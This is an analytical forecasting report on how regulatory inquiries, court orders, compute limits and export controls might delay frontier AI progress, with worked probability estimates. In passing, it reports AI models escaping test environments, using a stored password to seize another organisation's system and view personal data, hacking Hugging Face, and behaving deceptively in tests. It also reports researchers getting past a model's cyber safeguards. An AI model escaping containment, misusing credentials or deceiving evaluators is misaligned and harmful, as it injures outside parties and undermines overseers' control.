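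The last figure is an extrapolation that few people would rely on, since nobody knows whether the faster rate will last five years. The slower rate fits the period of the Google case fairly well. When the Justice Department sued, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3, which METR later estimated to have a time horizon of about nine seconds. When the judge announced the remedies, GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, roughly 900 times as long, or nearly ten doublings.

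Counting from when the lawsuits were filed understates how long the process took, because both followed investigations that began in 2019. Google's remedies came more than six years after its investigation began. If the FTC sued a frontier company in December 2026 and the case lasted as long as the one against Google, the remedies would come in November 2031, about four years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

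Settlements can be much quicker. The FTC began investigating Facebook's handling of personal data in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and announced a settlement 16 months later. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. But Facebook was already under a 2012 order, and the FTC could demand large penalties for breaking it. A company without such an order has less to lose by fighting.

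### Changes without an order

Companies sometimes change course before an authority orders them to. To credit an inquiry with the change, a forecaster has to check whether the company had other reasons for it and whether the authority could have forced it.

In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after less than eight months. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made good progress. But the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission were all examining the partnership, and the seat was an obvious sign of influence. Days earlier, the Commission had said it would look further into the deal's exclusive terms.

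Regulatory scrutiny probably explains much of this decision. The FTC's study was only part of the cause, since scrutiny from the European authorities alone would have given Microsoft nearly the same reason to leave. The decision had very little effect on AI development, because Microsoft kept its contracts, its share of the profits and its access to OpenAI's technology.

A larger change came on 21 January 2025, four days after the FTC staff published their report, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. It accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not want to provide it. The CMA took the change into account when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

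Companies don't renegotiate a contract of that size in four days, so the timing doesn't show that regulators prompted the change. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build, and on the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres with other partners. Regulators may have made Microsoft more willing to agree. If so, they helped OpenAI get more computing power, which brought very capable AI slightly closer.

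Safety measures announced around the time of an inquiry may have other causes. In September 2025, the FTC opened a study of chatbots and asked seven companies how they limited harm to children and enforced their own age limits, according to its announcement. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had already announced parental controls or other protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), so the study can't have caused those announcements unless the companies expected it. Parents had recently sued over their children's deaths, which gave the companies enough reason to add protections without the study.

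In October 2025 Character.AI went further and said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. The study more plausibly played a part in this change, but the change had no obvious effect on frontier development.

#### OpenAI's restructuring

The best evidence that officials can change safety practice without winning a case comes from California and Delaware. State attorneys general supervise charities, including the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

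The attorneys general let OpenAI's revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on several conditions. In safety and security decisions, the directors of the new for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that would otherwise be allowed. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making important changes to these arrangements.

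OpenAI had strong reasons to accept the attorneys general's terms. They could have sued to block the restructuring, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its investment sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A regulator has far more leverage over a company that needs permission quickly than over one that can continue as before during a legal dispute. The FTC had no comparable leverage over the companies in its 2024 study.

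The conditions' effect on risk is harder to judge. OpenAI had set up its safety committee in 2024 and already given it the power to delay releases, so the attorneys general mostly made existing arrangements harder to remove. Much of the danger may also arise before a release. A power to stop releases would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, which Curi describes as involving unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

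The attorneys general therefore probably changed how OpenAI is governed, and may have had a small effect on catastrophic risk. In the worked example, voluntary change had a 40% chance of happening and a 10% chance of mattering if it did. Past inquiries fit that pattern. Scrutiny may have caused several changes, but hardly any of them clearly affected timelines or risk.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

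Accounts conflict about when the FTC began its current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency told CBS News that it began in the summer, but a senior official told the New York Post on 30 September that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago". *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same official said it began before the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

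Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also report that the investigation began before OpenAI's model went rogue. If so, the hack can't explain why Ferguson opened the investigation, though it may well explain what his staff later asked.

The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September, a day after the heads of AI companies signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. The agency was looking for violations of the FTC Act and planned to question METR, among other organisations.

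The FTC sent its demands, which ran to more than 50 pages, on 14 October, and a spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. OpenAI then promised to "engage constructively". According to Stanciuc, eight states sued OpenAI the same day. Those states do not depend on the FTC.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that Trump set up. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused government websites, the group told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix them. If companies now report more incidents, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to this instruction, the FTC's demands or the bad publicity.

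The latest publicly reported step is the 26 October demand for testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, before one of the largest stock market listings in history. In its filing for the listing, it warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC has announced no complaint or settlement.

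#### What Anthropic changed in the meantime

The filing also describes changes that a forecaster might wrongly credit to the FTC. In *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, Almazora (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. Four of its models had also escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error had given an outside partner's test environment internet access it was not supposed to have.

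In one session, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. The company suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

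Nothing in Almazora's account links these decisions to the FTC. The escapes themselves gave Anthropic a reason to stop the tests, and the risk of theft gave it a reason to delay pretraining. Anthropic might have acted sooner because it knew regulators and investors were watching, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Anthropic voluntarily delayed a frontier training run by a month. No inquiry in the table is known to have caused a delay that long. Lifland estimated that such a delay may put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days if other research continues.

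#### Why it might matter more than the 2024 study

A company could answer every question in the 2024 study without examining its safety practices. Lawyers and executives have to find out what happened and who knew in order to answer the new demands about security incidents and safeguards. Executives who may have to testify under oath about a safeguard have a personal reason to make sure it works.

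The investigation can also end in an order. The FTC's usual settlement after a data breach requires the company to run a security programme for 20 years and pay an outside assessor to check it every two years. A similar order for AI could require isolated test environments, monitoring of agents and prompt reports of escapes. Such rules would address the 2026 incidents directly and might lower risk without delaying AI much.

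To get such an order in a contested case, the FTC would have to show that the companies' conduct was deceptive or unfair. Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the conduct's benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson has taken a narrow view of this rule. In his dissent from the Rytr settlement, he objected to punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive.

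When an agent escapes from a test, however, no dishonest customer is responsible. Zweifel-Keegan writes that liability under consumer protection law extends to what autonomous agents do, although criminal hacking laws may not extend as far. Ferguson could therefore bring a case without contradicting his dissent. Proving substantial injury to consumers might be harder, since many of the known victims were companies or government agencies, and Anthropic described its own impact on real websites as minimal.

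Deception may be easier to prove. If a company advertised safeguards it did not have, the FTC could sue over the advertising without showing that any agent had hurt anyone. But the company could comply by making more modest claims and leaving its safeguards as they were.

The investigation could also make safety practice worse. METR relies on companies to show it confidential information about their models, and companies may share less if they expect the FTC to demand METR's records. Anthropic warned investors that the government would probably scrutinize it disproportionately, which could leave its competitors' practices unchanged.

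A forecaster can use these points to revise the earlier estimate that an order in this investigation has a 15% chance of coming in time. If the FTC settled as quickly as it did with Facebook, an order would arrive around the end of 2027. Doubling that 15% chance to 30% would raise the probability that a case leads to an order that matters from 1.8% to 3.6%.

Voluntary change could easily contribute more. If there is a 60% chance that the investigation leads OpenAI or Anthropic to change its safety practices, and a 15% chance that such a change matters, the combined chance is 9%. Both numbers are guesses, but the second is more important to improve because companies under this much pressure will almost certainly change something. Judging by the incidents of 2026, the useful signs would be whether they isolate their test environments better, notice escapes sooner, and tell outsiders about them.

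## How limits on a company or on computing power would delay progress

The worked example assumed that successful litigation would delay very capable AI by six months. Forecasters can't check that figure against past inquiries, because none is known to have limited how a company trains its models. They have to estimate the delay from what makes AI improve, mainly computing power and better algorithms, and from how much an order would limit each.

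In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived the rule that if a developer's computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon of its AI also grows half as fast. They studied what would happen if companies could not keep buying chips at the same pace until 2030, but the rule applies equally to a slowdown that a regulator imposes.

### From computing power to time horizons

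The argument uses four quantities:

- *Y*, the time horizon at 50% reliability
- *C*, the computing power that goes into training an AI model
- *E*, the computing power that goes into experiments on new algorithms
- *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms (if *A* doubles, a training run achieves what once took a run twice as large)

Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the horizon depends only on the product of efficiency and training computing power:

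*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*),

where *F* can be any smooth function. They then borrow an equation that economists use for how research produces ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Running more experiments speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, while β determines how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as algorithms improve. The equation omits the number of researchers, on the assumption that a developer has plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

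If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms eventually settle into a steady rate of improvement too. The extra experiments then exactly make up for the growing difficulty, which happens when

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*.

The first equation also implies that

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computing power rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If a company always splits its research computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, and combining the last two equations gives

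growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing power.

The rule is proportional only if γ stays constant. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates, so under the equation γ must have been roughly constant too.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, ten times the training computing power would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stayed the same, and 7.7 times as long if ten times as many experiments also improved the algorithms.

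To test whether γ is constant, they looked at two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so *A* hardly varies within a family. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

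The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families. It also tests only the link between computing power and horizons. The line would be straight whether chips or researchers limited the discovery of new algorithms.

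### A 2025 scenario that events have overtaken

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the returns to computing power diminish, as the flattening line might suggest, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

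This scenario dates from November 2025, and progress has since been much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was a little over two hours, so reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take a little over six more doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a rough extrapolation puts that milestone in early 2029, which matches the scenario's baseline. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, AI would get there in mid-2027, before the scenario's slowdown begins, so a limit on computing power that took effect in 2028 would be too late to delay the milestone.

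### Halving growth for a year

Suppose every frontier developer's research computing power would normally quadruple in 12 months, but an order halves its growth rate, so it only doubles. By the proportional rule, developers would make only six months' worth of progress that year. At the earlier pace, a ten-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours instead of 33.

Six months is close to the upper limit. The slowdown in training computing power takes effect at once, but algorithms lose speed gradually, over a period of months. If they did not slow down at all during the year, the delay would be

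12 × 0.5 × 1/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 3.1 months,

because training computing power accounts for only about half of the growth in horizons. On these assumptions, then, the order costs between three and six months.

The delay lasts if chipmakers produce fewer chips or sell them to other industries, because developers then resume normal growth from a lower level. But if developers stockpile chips and switch them all on when the order ends, their computing power jumps back to its old path and most of the delay disappears within months. A regulator who limits the use of chips but not their purchase may therefore delay progress by much less than the length of the order.

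### Stopping only the leading company

Most regulatory action targets one company. Suppose a court stops the leading developer from improving its AI for 12 months, while the runner-up, three months behind, continues as before. The table shows each company's position in months of progress relative to the leader's level on the day of the order.

| Months after the order | Leader | Runner-up | Frontier if there had been no order | Delay to the frontier |
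|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The frontier stands still for three months, until the runner-up catches up. After that the runner-up sets the frontier, and the world is always three months behind where it would have been. In general,

delay to the frontier = the shorter of the order's length and the runner-up's gap.

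The order sets the leader back a year and leaves it nine months behind its competitor, but a longer order would not delay the frontier any further. To delay the frontier by a full year, the court would also have to stop every developer less than a year behind the leader.

Stopping Anthropic alone might delay the frontier by less than three months. Anthropic tracks capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An unreleased Anthropic model scored 175.8 in August 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 three months later, in November. The true gap was probably smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one, and by November OpenAI also had a better model that it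 had not released.

The calculation assumes that the runner-up's pace does not change. The runner-up might slow down if it had been learning from the leader's published work, or if its managers feared that their company would be stopped next. It might also speed up by hiring researchers who left the stopped company and brought their knowledge with them. A few dozen of the right people could perhaps close most of a three-month gap in weeks.

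Freed computing power could matter even more. Suppose the two companies are the same size and the leader rents all its research chips to the runner-up. Doubling the runner-up's training computing power would make the horizon 2^0.454 ≈ 1.37 times as long, a gain that would take 3.2 months at the earlier pace and would be enough to cancel the delay. The runner-up could also run twice as many experiments. Once these had improved its algorithms, the total gain would be 6.2 months, and the court would have brought the frontier forward by about three months. The court could avoid this by requiring the leader to use its chips only to serve customers.

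### Whether researchers are the bottleneck

All these figures depend on the assumption that a shortage of chips, not of research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax it by adding human researchers:

growth of *Y* = γ × [growth of *C* + (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × growth of *E* + α × growth of labour)],

where α, the weight on labour, is about 0.67. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that rate while the growth of computing power halves, horizons grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%. The 12-month order then costs 5.4 months, which is hardly different.

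The difference becomes large if AI does the research. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

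Cotra then estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Capability depends on training computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace of overall progress through algorithms alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

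If labour rises tenfold over one year and computing power normally quadruples, the terms in square brackets in the appendix's equation add up to 3.29, using natural logarithms for growth. Halving the growth of computing power reduces the sum to 2.38, or 28% less, so the 12-month order now delays progress by about 3.3 months. This delay is shorter than before, but it holds back about as much capability because AI is also improving faster. At the current pace, 3.3 months is nearly one doubling of the time horizon, while six months at the earlier pace was slightly less than that.

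AI agents that do research also need chips, so a limit on all of a developer's research computing power would restrict both how many agents it could use and how many experiments they could run. If labour and computing power both grew half as fast, the delay would again be six months. A limit that covered only training and experiments would still allow the agents to look for better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, at about 80%. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the extra progress comes from that computing power. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

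The speed-up may also have happened simply because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, a possibility the blogger nostalgebraist raises in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If that explanation is right, research labour may have grown much less than tenfold, and the original rule is closer to the truth. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

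#### What the pretraining data add

Another sign of faster research is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. This loss measures how badly an AI model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

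Steady growth in computing power does not easily explain a sudden sevenfold change. It might mean that AI had begun to do much of the research, but the LessWrong user gw offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. That would make the acceleration partly a one-off. It would also suggest that a company can recover quickly from a long delay, so a temporary limit might not have the lasting effect a regulator hopes for.

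The loss data are therefore weak evidence about whether labour is the bottleneck. They are also an imperfect measure of capability, since OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index did not accelerate nearly as much as its progress in reducing loss.

### Which computing power a limit covers

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's data by publishing his own company's (Kaplan, 2026). He also discussed whether developers should agree on limits based on loss. According to 机器之心, he wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure, even if it didn't limit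 the speed of its research.

Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. His account supports the theory's claim that experiments lead to better algorithms. It also shows that the size of a company's largest training run is a poor measure of the computing power it uses to make progress.

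The difference matters a great deal for regulation. If a cap froze the size of training runs for a year while experiments kept growing, the growth of *C* would be zero and the growth of *A* would be unchanged. By the proportional rule's figures, this would remove

1/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

of the growth in horizons, a delay of about six months. But a cap of 10^26 operations would remove nothing from a developer whose runs are already smaller. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to decide which models count as frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold ten times lower.

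*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous AI. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement applied only to "most" of its models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations.

#### Algorithms that need scale

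Freezing the size of training runs might also slow algorithmic progress, because some algorithms help only large models. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

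Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. He is interested in whether AI could improve its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerated without any more chips. This depends on

*r* = growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research inputs.

Improvement in AI researchers slows down if *r* is below 1, but if *r* is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such explosion occurs, so the delays they estimate apply only until one begins. After that, a regulator who only stopped developers from adding chips might achieve very little.

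*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more sceptical about algorithms, attributing less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency since 2018 to better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs about 600 times less to train. The saving plausibly breaks down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from technical optimisation and 8 from better data.

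If much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data, limits on computing power would slow it more than if it came from better algorithms alone. This is because developers use large AI models to write training material for later ones, which takes a lot of chips. How much algorithms contribute is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms had improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

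#### Moving effort to another stage

Developers can also respond to a limit on one stage of training by doing more of another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss until they could monitor their AI better. The scores that Kaplan used against this idea appear in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

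| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better ways to train. A forecaster who estimates the delay from a cap on one stage should subtract the time a company can make up in the others. A limit on total research computing power leaves less room to make up time this way.

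### What a no-slowdown forecast leaves out

Measuring a delay requires a baseline, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the most detailed available. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which was their reading of METR's findings. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

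The group's condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" excludes a legal pause, a treaty, an agreement between companies to slow down, and a court order that halts training. It does not exclude accidental delays, such as a shortage of chips or a failed training run. An antitrust order that delayed training is harder to classify if nobody intended it to slow AI down.

The group's August forecasts had a stricter condition, that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks breaks that condition. It probably does not break the condition in the later forecasts, since six weeks may not be "substantial". The two sets of dates therefore apply to slightly different scenarios.

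Anyone who quotes 2027 as the year when such AI will arrive, without the condition, is treating the chance of a substantial slowdown as zero. To put regulation back in, a reader needs the chance *q* that a limit takes effect in time and the delay *d* that it would cause at the frontier. The chance that the milestone arrives by a given date is then

P(by date) = (1 − *q*) × P₀(by date) + *q* × P₀(by date minus *d*),

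where P₀ is the no-slowdown forecast. Suppose that forecast gives a 65% chance by the end of December 2027, 50% by the end of September and 35% by the end of June. If there is a 20% chance of a limit that delays the whole frontier by six months, the chance by the end of December becomes

0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 35% = 59%.

If the limit stops only the leading company and delays the frontier by three months, the figure is 62%. These inputs are all invented, but they show why even a fairly likely limit may not change a forecast much. A reader who thought a six-month delay was 80% likely would get 41%.

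*q* should count only limits that begin early enough to affect the milestone. A reader might give a 20% chance to a limit before 2030, but if three quarters of that comes from laws that would take effect in 2028 or later, only 5% applies to a milestone at the end of 2027. The chance of reaching the milestone by then therefore falls only from 65% to 63.5%. Fast progress leaves governments less time to act, though it may also alarm them into acting sooner, so it is better to estimate *q* separately for fast and slow progress than to apply one average to both.

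Export controls have affected the supply of chips for years, so trends from that period already include some of their effect. Including the existing controls in *q* would count that effect twice, so *q* should cover only changes to those controls or new limits.

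## What happened when governments restricted AI models and chips

The delays estimated so far come from a model of AI progress. Governments have also restricted AI products and chips several times. A forecaster can treat each restriction as a natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that affects some companies or countries but not others. The unaffected ones show roughly what would have happened to the rest without the restriction.

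| Restriction | In force | What stopped | What continued | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order on two Claude models | 12–30 June 2026 | Customers' use of both models | Use of older Claude models | Anthropic's progress before and after |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | From March 2026 | Use of Claude in defence work | Other sales, and development | Anthropic's competitors |
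| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | April 2023 | Normal access from Italy | Access elsewhere, and other AI tools | Software developers in nearby countries |
| US chip controls on China | Since 2022 | Legal sales of the best chips | Chinese chips, smuggling and renting abroad | US data centres and models |

### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

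After the government heard about Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control order on Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. This included foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

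Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter relied on two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

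Both uses were new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order ended so quickly that its legality remains largely untested.

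On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what changed in between. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It also made four commitments to the government:

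- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick reports of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

#### An upper limit on the delay

Suppose the order had stopped all development at Anthropic for 18 days. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so Anthropic would have lost

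18 / 110 ≈ 0.16 doublings,

or about a sixth of one. Its best model on any later date would then have a time horizon about 11% shorter than otherwise. The whole frontier would have slipped by 18 days at most, and by less if a competitor was closer behind than that.

The real delay was probably far smaller. Anthropic could keep training new models, and the order affected its research mainly through foreign employees, who lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and to Fable 5 for slightly longer. If they did 40% of the company's research and worked 25% more slowly with older models, both of which are invented figures, the loss would be

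0.40 × 0.25 × 14 = 1.4 days

of research work. Chips that would have served Fable 5's customers may also have been free for research in the meantime, which would offset some of this. But if the order had lasted a year, the same assumptions would give a loss of about five weeks.

Nothing since then suggests a larger setback. Anthropic was still at or near the frontier in August, and its progress sped up in the year to October. This evidence is too coarse to show a delay of a day or two, but it would probably have shown a long interruption.

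#### Whether the order made the models safer

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But the technique seems to have let people do very little that they couldn't do otherwise, so blocking it probably doesn't reduce risk much. Anthropic reports that older and cheaper models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of them. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have used another model instead.

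Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the order had little room to improve them. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes Fable 5 somewhat less useful to people who fix software.

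The commitments could matter more, since government testers who see a model before release may find dangers that its developer missed. However, the commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic had already worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years. The commitments also deal mostly with people who misuse AI, and better screening of users' requests would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping in July.

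Taken together, the order may have reduced catastrophic risk slightly, mostly through closer government testing.

#### What other companies learned

On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. By November, customers were using its GPT-6 models.

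OpenAI agreed to a staged release without a government order, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's example. But it might have agreed anyway, because President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation on releases. The delay applied to the public, not to OpenAI's own researchers.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that build products on AI models to find every system that relied on a frontier model, check which foreign employees could access it, and decide in advance which model they would switch to. If enough customers do this, the next order of this kind will disrupt them less and put less commercial pressure on the developer.

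The order may have made researchers more careful about whom they tell when they find a flaw. Amazon found one that Anthropic considered minor, and within days the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market. A company that depends on a frontier model might now keep such a finding to itself. Anthropic has tried to counter this with a programme for reporting jailbreaks and a scale for rating their severity. The scale rates a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low, at least on how much it adds to existing tools.

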